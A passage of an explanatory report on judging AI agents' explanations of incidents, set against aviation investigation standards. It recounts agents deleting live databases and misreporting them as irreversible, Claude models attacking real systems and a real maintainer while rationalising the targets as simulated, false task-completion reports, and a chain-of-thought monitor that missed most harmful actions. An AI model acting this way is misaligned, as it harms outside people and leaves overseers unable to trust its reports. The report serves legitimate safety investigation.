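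The omitted details matter because they suggest repairs that work whatever led the agent to act, whether a guess, a misreading or a mistaken instruction. Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but commands sent directly by software took effect at once. Railway has since added the same delay to those commands. If it had done so earlier, Crane could have restored the volume himself. Replit's separation of test and live databases gives similar protection.

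The agent's behaviour contributed to the failure, as did the permissions. Abdelwahab points out that automated deployment programs had long used the same commands, and those programs don't search unrelated files for keys. A developer should want to know what led the agent to behave this way, but its confession is weak evidence of that. Railway also had a reason to emphasise the agent's unpredictability, just as Crane had a reason to emphasise Railway's design.

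### Is it a mistake to ask?

Creative Collaboration's *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025) bases its case on the randomness in a model's answers about its own capabilities, and on other parts of the product that shape what the user sees. The cases of Replit's agent and Grok's suspension support this view. In both, users asked about something outside the model's own actions, and the model answered confidently without the necessary information.

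Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's claims about the database if he had known how unreliable such answers were. Missing documentation is enough to explain the false claim about rollback, whether or not AI systems can lie. James Hendler, a computer scientist quoted in Communications of the ACM, says they can't, because lying requires an intention to deceive and AI systems have none.

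The advice goes too far if it means users should never ask. Grok's answer in May 2025 pointed to a hidden instruction that xAI later confirmed and that outsiders had few other ways to learn about. The PocketOS agent's answer gave Crane a list of checks to look for in the log. Opus 5's report was correct and arrived before the developer had noticed the damage. These answers concerned instructions, commands and results that were probably in the models' contexts.

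After saving the session, a user whose agent has just failed can therefore reasonably ask it which commands it ran and what each one returned. For questions about backups, account suspensions or what the company's software can do, the user should consult the documentation or the company. Asking the agent why it acted as it did does little harm if the user treats the answer as a guess, but acting on the answer without checking it, or publishing it as the cause, can do harm.

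### Why these cases give no error rate

The true and false claims in these incidents don't show that agents are generally reliable about events and unreliable about motives, because the incidents aren't a representative sample. People publicise an incident when the damage is dramatic or the agent's answer is quotable. An accurate but dull explanation of a minor mistake rarely becomes news, and nobody knows how many such explanations users receive.

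The selection probably also makes event claims look more accurate than they are. Crane and Baude already knew that their data was gone when their agents admitted deleting it, so a false denial would have been easy to spot. A false report of success may go unnoticed for months. *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 study of agents in a realistic setting, found several cases in which an agent reported a task as complete but the state of the system contradicted the report. Smyth and colleagues also found high rates of false completion claims in their tests.

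Most of the agents in these deletion cases ran on Claude models, including Replit's, which used Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to The Stack. This may only reflect how many people use Claude for coding, and it doesn't show that Claude deletes more data or explains itself worse than other models. A fair comparison would need the number of sessions for each model, including those that ended well.

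The later evidence also varies in quality. Replit, xAI and Railway each investigated a failure of their own product, and the only source for the Opus 5 case was the developer. None of the published accounts includes a complete transcript or a rerun. The table covers only claims about events, observations and reasons, because the published answers contain no clear claim about what would have changed the system's behaviour.

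| Incident and who asked | Events | What it noticed | Reasons | Source of later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's South Africa replies, May 2025: users on X | It had received an instruction: confirmed | No claim | The instruction caused the replies: supported. Its creators approved it: disputed | xAI |
| Replit, July 2025: Lemkin, in unpublished wording | It deleted live data: confirmed. It destroyed every version: false | Queries came back empty: unverified | Panic: unsupported | Replit's chief executive, and Lemkin's successful rollback |
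| Grok's suspension, August 2025: users, in several languages | X suspended it: confirmed, though Grok also called the screenshot fake | No claim | Several conflicting reasons: none established | Musk, who gave no details |
| PocketOS, April 2026: Crane asked why | It deleted the volume: confirmed. The loss was irreversible: false | It checked neither the volume nor the documentation: unverified | It wanted to fix the credentials and assumed only staging was at risk: plausible but unverified | Railway and Crane |
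| Opus 5, July 2026: nobody asked | It destroyed the database: supported | It noticed possible damage: supported by its warning | No clear claim beyond accepting blame | The developer only |
| Baude's files, November 2026: Baude, apparently after complaining | It deleted the files: supported | No claim | Carelessness: unsupported | Baude, who recovered the files from Dropbox |

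## How investigators reassessed a model's stated belief that it was in a simulation

A model's developer can test the model's explanations far more thoroughly than a user can, but may still accept them at first. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported that three of its Claude models had attacked real organisations because they believed the targets were simulated. Six weeks later, after testing that explanation in several ways, Anthropic withdrew it for the most serious case. In October the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published an investigation of a similar attack by one of the same models.

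### What Anthropic said in July

All three models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice network and find hidden text. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the machines connected. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems and then entered a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 took user data from a real company, and an unreleased research model broke into another organisation's system.

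Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) concluded that the false instructions had led the models to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations. The evidence for this belief was what the models had written while working. The paper called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which the model itself does not act as its developers intend.

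Some of the contrary evidence was already in the July report. Mythos 5 had written that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then argued again that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, which was the correct year.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, says the company should not have made such strong claims about belief "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It attributes the July claims to the hurry to disclose. It describes the model's behaviour as biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness in pursuing a task, rather than as an honest mistake.

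The July explanation suited Anthropic, because a misconfigured network is easier to fix than a model that behaves badly. Anthropic withdrew that explanation against its own interest, which is a reason to give the September findings more credit. Anthropic still chose the methods and the data, although it has published the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation.

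### Reading the chain of thought again

The Mythos 5 run contained about 1,880 actions. Anthropic measured how often the model, in its chain of thought, treated the evidence those actions returned as simulated or real. The model described the evidence as part of the simulation 72% of the time and didn't address whether it was real 27% of the time. It clearly labeled the evidence as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, or 1%. When security companies' scanners installed the software, the model described them as scripted actors in the exercise.

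Five times, the model responded to signs that its environment was real by noting that its next step would work whether the internet was real or simulated. It made none of these remarks while considering a harmful action, so they are weak evidence that it was indifferent to harm. But if its conduct had depended on whether the internet was real, one would expect it to have tested this systematically, and it never did.

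Seeing "this is a simulation" before each harmful step doesn't show that the belief caused the step, because the same words would appear if the model had been going to take the step anyway and had written a justification first. Readers will naturally take the statement as the reason, and an AI monitor that Anthropic tested made the same mistake. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the chain of thought, and about 50% when it saw only the instructions, commands and results. Hiding the reasoning doesn't always help, though, because the same monitor would probably have missed the research model's attack if that model had not written about the harm it was causing.

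### Showing the evidence to fresh copies

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the signs it had dismissed, Anthropic next showed separate copies of the model each tool result without the rest of the session and asked whether the result came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system.

So the model didn't lack the knowledge to interpret the results. But the contrast between 79% and 1% exaggerates the bias. The fresh copies had to answer a direct question, while the original model was free to say nothing about it. They also hadn't read the instruction that there was no internet access, which was legitimate evidence because it came from the people running the exercise. A careful reader who trusted it would also have called fewer results real than the fresh copies did. Still, the instruction can't easily excuse the model's failure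 to check even once whether it was true, despite reading so many signs that it wasn't.

### Questioning the model partway through

The investigators also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the software, around action 70, the model acknowledged possible real-world effects in about 88% of answers. That figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the software, around action 1,400. It fell even though the evidence over this period mostly pointed towards the internet being real.

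The rate then jumped to about 40% after the software running the session replaced the history with a summary for the second time. An investigator who asked only once could therefore have reported either that the model knew about the risk or that it didn't, depending on when they asked.

The stated audience also affected the answers. When the question described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read, the share of answers acknowledging harm rose from 13% to 27%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model holds back such concerns when it addresses people. The word "private" could also have suggested to the model that there was something to confess. Either way, the answers depended on something other than the evidence about the internet.

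Sometimes the model admitted a small chance of harm, and the investigators asked why it was going ahead. It withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated in 56% of these cases, and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange it had put the chance that the target was real at 5%. When challenged, it called this "a lazy hedge" and lowered the figure to 1 or 2%.

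Anthropic argues that two contradictory answers can't both be honest reports of the model's beliefs. But the second answer may be a new estimate made under pressure rather than a correction of a fixed belief. The contradiction shows that neither figure reliably reflects what the model "thought". It doesn't show that the model lied, and Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading.

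### Editing the evidence and running the model again

If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed the internet was simulated, making the internet look more real should have reduced the attacks. Anthropic tested this by editing the transcript at two early points and rerunning the model for five turns from each point, with another model generating the tool results.

At the later point, just before the model committed to its plan, signs of a real system raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. In one run, it wrote that the site looked real, or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless". This result counts most against the July explanation because the change in the model's stated belief didn't affect how often it went ahead.

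When the investigators added a line stating that the address was a live host on the public internet, rather than that it might be one, the model never published the software by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. Its view of the environment therefore did affect its actions once no doubt remained, even though the July account was wrong to explain them by an honest belief that the model was in a simulation. It seems to have needed near certainty that people would be affected before it stopped, when a modest chance should have been enough.

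Another experiment suggests that the model's own recent activity also made it more likely to continue. Without a reminder about scope, the model never stopped. The investigators then inserted a reminder from the user that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder.

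These reruns have limits. The invented tool results may not have been realistic, and each rerun started from a history in which the model had already begun to go wrong. Other AI models classified most of the outputs, and people could check only some of them. Among the rerun results, Anthropic has most confidence in comparisons between conditions, where a classifier's errors should matter less than for a single rate. Yet it says that, of all the evidence, it generally trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That ranking is surprising after July, and the September case is convincing because of the comparisons.

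### Weak evidence from inside the model

Anthropic also used two tools to look for doubts that the model hadn't written down. One describes the model's activations in a paragraph of text. The other measures how closely the activations resemble those that usually come before a given word.

Of the 234 actions whose reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated, 44 (19%) had a description indicating that it was real. Activations associated with words of doubt such as "perhaps" were slightly more common where the model called the environment simulated (11.6% of text positions) than in a matched sample (8.2%). Of the 2,430 answers in which the model said its actions were harmless, 103 (4%) had descriptions that repeatedly mentioned rationalising.

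Anthropic calls these results inconclusive and says its description tool can produce false details. "Building a justification for continuing" may just describe an answer in which the model argues that it can continue. Karvonen and colleagues found that such tools didn't improve predictions of a model's behaviour, which is another reason for caution. These results alone would have given Anthropic little reason to withdraw the July explanation.

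### Two models whose explanations fared better

The same methods gave different results for the other models. The research model, which was about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the practice machine shut down automatically. It then spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that this internet was a complete replica. Late in the run it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped attacking it.

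Opus 4.7 wrote that the website and its users were real, and never claimed that its target was simulated. But it took them to be part of the exercise because the company's name nearly matched the fictional target's and the site was reachable. So investigators needed to test whether it acted because it thought it had permission.

| Model, and what the investigators measured | Change to the text | Rate before | Rate after |
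|---|---|---|---|
| Research model: stopped within 10 actions of seeing the company's name | Made the company look fictitious | 5.5% | 0% |
| | Began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real | 5.5% | 100% |
| | Began its reasoning with a statement that the target was simulated | 5.5% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7: acted on the real company's system | Added a record showing an established business | 69% | 67% |
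| | Added a notice on the system that access was not permitted | 69% | 23% |
| | Added an operator's note prohibiting access | 69% | 0% |

The results best supported Opus 4.7's explanation. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, as one would expect of a model that already said it was real, while evidence that the model lacked permission made a large difference. This doesn't make the belief reasonable, since the model questioned its authorisation in only 1.5% of reruns. When the investigators asked whether it was authorised, it said yes 75% of the time, but when they asked who had authorised it and whether this covered a real company's system, it always conceded that nobody had.

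The research model's actions also depended on whether it treated the target as real. The 100% figure overstates how much ordinary evidence would help, since the investigators wrote the conclusion into the model's reasoning. The model's reading of the evidence was also biased. It labelled 31% of the evidence from its tests as signs of a real internet, whereas a fresh copy of the model labelled 66% that way.

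In July Anthropic had been somewhat encouraged that the research model decided to stop, noting that it was the newest of the three models. But as the table shows, the model stopped in only 5.5% of reruns. In the rest, it saw the same company name and was still attacking up to ten actions later. A single transcript, whether its outcome was good or bad, would have been poor evidence of the model's disposition.

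Investigators should be equally careful with the research model's confessions. They told the model that it had treated signs of simulation as decisive and explained away contrary signs, then asked whether this was biased. It at least partly agreed every time. But the question contained the accusation, and models often accept accusations, so these answers don't establish that the model was more forthright than Mythos 5 was in its denials. The comparison with fresh copies is better evidence of the bias than the model's agreement.

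### AISI's separate investigation

AISI had found its own incident in July, in a test where it had deliberately allowed internet access. Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that a human rejected the code and that Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions AISI recorded across all the models it was testing. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

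Here too the model had described its targets as simulated "personas". In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that description by editing the summary from which the model resumed its work. They replaced misleading words, changing "personas" to "people", and then added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise and that the attack would affect real people. They ran each version 25 times with invented tool results so that nobody could be harmed. Separately, they asked the model about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

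With about four clarifications in the summary, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. When the summary also contained a section headed with an instruction not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs. The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but any failure to follow such a plain instruction is troubling.

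In any interview with a model, a correct answer to "would this harm a real person?" shows that the model can work out the answer when someone asks, but not that it used the answer when it acted. An investigator who heard the correct answer might wrongly conclude that the model had attacked with full knowledge of the harm.

The experiment was more difficult for the model than the number of clarifications suggests. The edited summary still listed the attack among the next steps, so the model was reading a plan and objections to it in the same document. "Continuing" included preparing an attack as well as attempting one. These points could explain some of the runs, but a model that notices such a conflict should stop or ask, particularly when the document states that people will be hurt.

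Five of the six other models in the main comparison also attacked in many runs, although they said, when asked, that this would harm real people. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 clearly attacked in circumstances where the models answered yes.

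### Was Mythos 5 simply confused?

The model could plausibly have been confused rather than biased in its reasoning. The instructions in Anthropic's exercise were false, and such exercises normally include realistic fakes. Anthropic adds that much of its training takes place in simulated environments, which may incline its models to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure. A model with that habit could misread good evidence even if it had no tendency to favour convenient conclusions. The model also stopped its original plan when it received an explicit message that the host was live.

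However, simple confusion should produce errors in both directions. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and every one supported the answer that allowed the attack to continue. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was artificial, though many human programmers keep one. It also argued that the maintainer must be part of the exercise because a responsible exercise would never require an attack on a stranger, which assumes that the exercise required the attack.

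Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The arguments also became more frequent as its attack went on. An AI judge that saw only the commands and results found that new evidence counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, and supported a link in only one.

The researchers knew the maintainer was real when they drew up their list, so they may have spotted bad arguments for the false answer more easily than bad arguments for the true one. Readers who didn't know the answer would probably have found a smaller imbalance, but the researchers' hindsight can hardly explain the model's behaviour after 16 clarifications.

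Both explanations could be true. People who rationalise often believe what they say, and a model could reach a false conclusion because it favoured finishing the task, then reason consistently from that conclusion. The evidence supports the claim that a tendency to favour finishing the task shaped Mythos 5's conclusions about its surroundings. It remains unclear whether the model really believed those conclusions, and Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. A developer can act without settling this, because a model that attacks when it is only fairly sure its targets are fake needs correcting in either case.

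### Why newer models did better

Both organisations built simulated exercises to see how common the behaviour was, and Mythos 5 did worst in both.

| Model | Took a severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider (AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

The columns measure different things. Anthropic counted faking an identity or deceiving someone as severely harmful, and its exercises used an AI model to try to provoke bad behaviour. The ordering of the models is therefore more informative than the rates, and neither column predicts how often such attacks would occur in ordinary use.

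Simulated replications are also particularly awkward here because a model that calls them simulated is right. In every harmful run of Anthropic's exercise, the model had described at least some of what it encountered as fake. AISI left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of its main analysis of the incident because the model was so often aware of the simulation. In AISI's broader exercises, the model called its tool results fabricated in 89% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues nonetheless advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour in such tests as important evidence, because models in the July incidents also called real targets simulated.

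AISI says it can't tell how much of the newer Claude models' improvement is explained by their awareness of being tested. It found that Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer models did so far more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the two organisations as disagreeing about the cause, with one crediting better training and the other awareness of being tested, but AISI's position is more cautious than that.

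Anthropic has evidence that AISI lacked. While developing Mythos 5, Anthropic left out some training tasks that rewarded the model for accepting a legitimate obstacle and giving up, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. It now considers this a mistake. It trained another version from a checkpoint midway through training, using a wider set of these tasks. On a scale where 1 is best and 10 is worst, that version averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and 5.2 for the checkpoint.

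Because both versions came from the same checkpoint, this is good evidence that training affects the behaviour. It doesn't rule out AISI's concern, since the scores came from simulated scenarios and the extra training could have made the model better at recognising them. The improvement also wasn't uniform. When Anthropic had Opus 5 continue the research model's transcript from just before the attack on neighbouring systems, Opus 5 backed off less often than the research model had.

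The newer Claude models usually wrote that they were declining an attack because it was out of scope or harmful, whereas Mythos 5 more often cited practical obstacles. Taken at face value, this difference supports Anthropic's explanation. But a model that suspected its conduct was being tested might also write that an attack was out of scope or harmful, and these reasons come from the chain of thought, which misled Anthropic in July. Investigators could check the reasons by removing the signs of a test and seeing whether the models still decline.

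## How much corroboration each kind of claim needs

Anthropic could correct its July explanation because it still had the model and the transcripts. Many investigators have neither but must still decide what to publish. They can state a claim as a finding if they have enough corroboration, meaning evidence that doesn't depend on the person or model that made the claim. Otherwise, they can only report who made the claim and in what circumstances.

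The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) explains its standard in *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* (2008). Its investigators first ask whether a proposed factor existed, and then whether it influenced the accident or another contributing factor. A nurse may have been tired, for example, but have set the pump wrongly because two buttons look alike. Both existence and influence have to be "probable", which the ATSB defines as more than 66% likely. Event and noticing claims are mostly about existence, while reason and counterfactual claims are about influence.

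### The minimum for each claim

The minimums below are a proposal based on the experiments and cases already described, not an official rule.

| Claim | Minimum for an operator | Minimum for a model | Why they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | A recording, a physical trace, or a second witness who gave an account before the two talked | A tool result, log or system state that the agent could not have altered | An operator may be the only source, but an agent's actions normally leave a record |
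| Noticing | Evidence that the sign was there to notice, and an early, unprompted mention of it | Evidence that the text was in its context, and a reference to it written before the act | An operator can perceive things that no recorder stores |
| Reason | A remark, message or action from before the outcome that fits this reason better than the alternatives | Reruns in which changing the cited factor affects the behaviour more than an unimportant edit does | Nobody can rerun a person's decision |
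| Counterfactual | No support is enough, so report it as an opinion | Reruns with the proposed change, compared with unchanged reruns | Nobody can rerun a person's decision |

An operator's claim about what they noticed needs fairly little corroboration, because people report what they attended to much better than why they acted. The investigator must still check the claim against any recording that covers it, since the captain of Flight 1549 was wrong about his own airspeed. A model's failure to mention something in its context is weak evidence that the model wasn't influenced by it. *Reasoning for No Reason*, an article on Anthropic's 2025 hint experiments, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it appeared to have used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

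A claim about why a model acted must pass a stricter test than a claim about why a human operator did. A pilot's remark on a cockpit recording can support his stated reason, but an agent's chain of thought can't establish the agent's. A developer might call this unfair, but rerunning the model is often easy, and the Mythos 5 case showed why it is necessary, because evidence that the target was real changed what the model wrote without changing how often it went ahead. The lower standard for operators also supports only a weaker conclusion. An investigator can write that a pilot "probably" closed the valve because of the warning light, but not that he would have left it open without the light.

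Explanations with several steps need extra care. In an ATSB example, a shift roster makes a ship's first mate tired, and the tiredness leads to a mistake. If each link is 67% likely, the probability that the roster led to the mistake could be as low as 45%. The ATSB accepts this because judging each link separately helps it find organisational problems far back in the chain. Readers can easily misunderstand this, so a report should give the likelihood of each link and avoid implying that the whole chain is equally likely.

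Some claims need more than the minimum corroboration. Australian courts use the Briginshaw scale, which requires stronger evidence for findings that are more serious, more inherently unlikely or more damaging to someone. The ATSB doesn't apply the scale routinely, partly because its purpose isn't to assign blame. But readers will see blame in a finding that a nurse knowingly ignored an alarm, or that a model intended harm, whatever the investigators' purpose, so investigators should apply a similar standard to such findings.

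### When two accounts count as one

Two pieces of evidence are independent if an error in one does not make the same error more likely in the other. Two pilots who discussed a warning light before their interviews may share a mistake, so their agreement adds less than it seems to. It can still add something, particularly if one of them wrote down what he saw before they talked.

The US Forest Service's *Accident Investigation Guide* (2005) tries to keep witnesses' accounts independent from the start. It asks for separate interviews and, if possible, that witnesses not attend a group session on coping with stress before being interviewed. If a manager decides that counselling can't wait, the witness should write a statement first. This humane compromise would also suit the joint debriefings that the Australian pilots' union recommends.

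A hundred answers from one model are even less independent than two friends' accounts. They come from the same weights and usually the same transcript, so an error in the first answer will probably recur in the rest. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about its actions, Anthropic noted that more answers about the same actions would hardly make the estimates more precise, because the answers were highly correlated.

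It can also be hard to see that one source depends on another. A company's timeline may repeat what its agent said. An AI model that reads the agent's transcript may adopt the agent's view of events, as Wijk and colleagues found with their analysis agents. Asking where each source got its information will expose most of these cases. The ATSB has its investigators consider whether the evidence is "converging or merely corroborating", which presumably means whether different kinds of evidence point to the same conclusion or there is just more of the same kind. It also warns against circular arguments. If the only evidence that an agent was confused is that it deleted the table, investigators can't use its confusion to explain the deletion.

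### An invented example with numbers

The probabilities in this example are invented. An investigator wants to know whether the coding agent deleted the orders table because of an instruction to keep the database tidy. Before hearing from the agent, the investigator thinks this is as likely as not, so the odds are 1 to 1. Each new piece of evidence changes the odds by a likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false).

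The agent cites the instruction. Suppose it would do so 90% of the time if the instruction was the real cause, and 60% of the time if it wasn't, because the instruction is an obvious thing to cite. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.60, or 1.5, which raises even odds to 1.5 to 1. That is a probability of 60%, which falls short of the ATSB's "probable".

The investigator then reruns the agent without the instruction, and deletions fall sharply. Suppose this result had an 80% chance if the claim was true and a 10% chance if it was false, a ratio of 8. The odds that the claim is true become 1.5 × 8 = 12 to 1, a probability of 92%. The ATSB's *Investigation report terminology* classes anything at 90% or more as "very likely". If deletions had not fallen sharply, the ratio would have been 0.20 ÷ 0.90, and the probability would have dropped to 25% despite the agent's explanation.

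Now suppose the investigator skips the rerun and asks ten copies of the agent, which all cite the instruction. If the other nine would agree with the first whether or not it was right, each of their answers has a ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 60%. Multiplying ten ratios of 1.5 together would treat the copies as independent witnesses and give odds of about 58 to 1, or 98%, which is higher than the probability after the rerun.

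A known bias or an interested source lowers the first ratio by making the explanation more likely even when it is false.

| Source of the explanation | Chance of giving it if true / if false | Ratio | Probability after the explanation | After the rerun as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, neutral question | 0.90 / 0.60 | 1.5 | 60% | 92% |
| Agent known to cite instructions for most mistakes | 0.90 / 0.80 | 1.13 | 53% | 90% |
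| Developer who benefits from the explanation | 0.90 / 0.85 | 1.06 | 51% | 89% |
| Agent, after a question that supplied the reason | 0.95 / 0.95 | 1 | 50% | 89% |
| Employee whose employer is harmed by it | 0.45 / 0.15 | 3 | 75% | 96% |

The employee's statement counts for more because it goes against the employer's interest, but an agent's admission should not get that extra weight, since models readily accept accusations. The last column also assumes that someone with no stake in the result ran the test. If the developer chose which reruns to publish, the ratio of 8 is too high.

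The starting odds matter too. With five equally plausible reasons for the deletion, each would start at odds of 1 to 4, and the neutral explanation and the rerun would together raise the probability of this reason to 75%. Investigators can rarely put reliable numbers on such judgements, as the ATSB acknowledges. The arithmetic is most useful for showing which assumption a conclusion depends on.

### When nothing can corroborate an account

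Sometimes corroboration is unavailable because the recording doesn't exist, the operator's colleagues have died or the company has withdrawn the model. After an airliner crashed near Lockhart River, Queensland, in 2005, the ATSB had no usable cockpit voice recording. It could not be more than 66% sure that poor teamwork had affected the crew's performance on that flight, so it made no such finding, even though many experts might have thought it likely that the crew had worked together poorly.

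Investigators can still publish what they know. The ATSB has one category for factors that increased risk but may or may not have contributed, and another for possible scenarios when it can't reach a firm finding. In either case, investigators should report who gave the account and when, what question prompted it, and what the source had already learned. They should also report what evidence they looked for but couldn't get, and why.

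An entry about an operator might read:

> Two days after the failure, before he had seen the maintenance data, the engineer told investigators that he had closed the valve because he heard a knocking sound. No recorder covered the area and nobody else was there. We could not establish whether the sound occurred or whether it influenced him.

An entry about a model might read:

> The developer told the agent about the lost data and then asked why it had deleted the table. The agent answered that it had thought the table held test data. Nothing it wrote before the deletion mentions this. We could not rerun the model because the provider had withdrawn it. We therefore make no finding about why the agent deleted the table.

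"Said", "wrote" and "answered" report an account without implying that it is true. "Realised" and "admitted" do imply that, and so does "believed" when only the account supports the belief. Anthropic wrote in July that "Claude believed the package registry it was using to be part of the simulation". If it had written "Claude repeatedly wrote that the registry was simulated", the sentence would not have needed correcting in September. Wijk and colleagues were more careful. They wrote that OpenAI "stated" it had seen no successful creation of Hugging Face accounts, so readers know whose claim it is.

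A reader may mistake "There was no evidence that the agent saw the warning" for a finding that the agent didn't see it, when nobody had saved the relevant part of the log. The ATSB advises its investigators to consider how capable a search was of finding the evidence before they rely on its absence.

### What official guidance asks for

Safety investigators generally have no formal rules of evidence, according to the ATSB, so a team may base a finding on one person's word if that person is convincing. Practical guides differ on how reliable witnesses are. The *Vehicle Accident Investigation Reference Booklet* (2017) calls physical evidence "much more reliable than witness statements". The US Forest Service says witnesses are usually the best source for the sequence of events. Auten (1988), in *Collision Investigations*, ranks physical evidence first but also values carefully evaluated statements.

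These positions are compatible if the guides are about different kinds of claims. Skid marks can show where a car braked, but may not show which of two people shouted first. *The accuracy of driver accounts of vehicle accidents* compared drivers' reports with physical evidence and reconstructions, and found that drivers recalled many of the events of their crashes. This supports using drivers' accounts of what happened, but the comparison didn't test the reasons they gave for their actions.

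In place of rules, the ATSB requires investigators to fill in an evidence table for every key finding. The table lists each relevant item of evidence, its strengths and weaknesses, and whether it supports the finding, opposes it, has no effect or has an uncertain effect. Investigators must include contrary evidence, and they treat the finding as unproven until the evidence is sufficient. For the coding agent, one row might contain its statement that the database table looked empty, with the comment "given after the developer complained; the log shows no query of this table". The evidence tables stay internal, but the published report separates the evidence from the analysis and the findings, as the ATSB's *About investigation reports* explains.

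Agencies also need to set their standard before they know how much attention a case will get. A review of the NTSB, quoted by the ATSB, found that "probable" meant different things in different investigations, and that the agency and outside parties demanded more certainty in the "hotter" ones. AI companies could face the opposite pressure, because they may want to explain an incident quickly when it is in the news.

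European guidance on AI incidents concentrates on what a company must report. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law-firm guide, lists a root cause analysis describing the outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including the inputs used. The provider can submit the initial report before this analysis but must record any information that is still missing. The European Commission issued a form for reporting serious incidents involving general-purpose models in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission has also published draft guidance and a separate template for high-risk AI systems.

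Asking for inputs is valuable. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes how testers extracted sensitive information from a Microsoft 365 Copilot agent by hiding malicious instructions in an email. An agent questioned about such a leak might truthfully answer that it was following instructions, and only the saved input would show whose instructions they were. But the root cause item sets no minimum evidence for naming a factor, so a provider could fill it in with the model's own explanation or one that suits the provider. Requiring the provider to add a sentence on how it tested each factor would fix much of this.

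METR's proposal to let outside investigators run the models involved comes closer to the standard in the table. The Decoder reports that METR also suggests, for deeper inquiries, removing parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. Neither method relies on the model's account of itself. However, companies can decline both proposals and still publish their own explanations.

### Is the standard too strict?

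A company whose agent has just deleted live data can't wait weeks for a finding before acting. Suppose removing the agent's permission to delete data would cost $500 in delays, and another deletion would cost $50,000. Removing the permission is worthwhile if it has more than a 1% chance of preventing another deletion. The agent's uncorroborated explanation may be enough to justify a cheap, reversible precaution like this, even though it isn't enough to support a published finding about the cause. ATSB investigators likewise regularly review their list of unproven factors for anything that needs urgent action.

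Investigators can also publish early. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) issues bulletins during an investigation, and *Special Bulletin S1/2016* (2016) describes its facts as "tentative and subject to alteration or correction". METR suggests that narrower initial investigations could establish basic facts while a full one continues. The first notice should describe events and leave out motives. Anthropic's July report correctly disclosed that its models had reached real systems, and could have done so just as quickly without explaining what the models believed. Labelling an explanation "preliminary" gives limited protection, because people often repeat it without the label.

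A stricter standard of proof can also exclude useful findings, however cautiously investigators word them. The ATSB rejected "beyond reasonable doubt" because most investigations would then identify few contributing factors, and the industry would learn less. An Australian inquiry into the health of F-111 maintenance workers chose "more likely than not" for a similar reason. Investigators should therefore be willing to recommend a fix for a hazard they have confirmed, even if they can't show that it contributed to the failure under investigation.

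Investigators who apply this standard should still listen to self-accounts, because an account needs no corroboration to be worth testing. Suppose an agent's instructions contain 60 lines and each test takes 20 runs. Testing every line would take 1,200 runs, while testing the three lines the agent cites would take 60. The investigator should still use some of the saved runs to test lines the agent didn't cite. In the invented example, the rerun alone would have raised the probability from 50% to 89%, so the agent's explanation added only about three percentage points as evidence. It was more useful for choosing which instruction to remove first.
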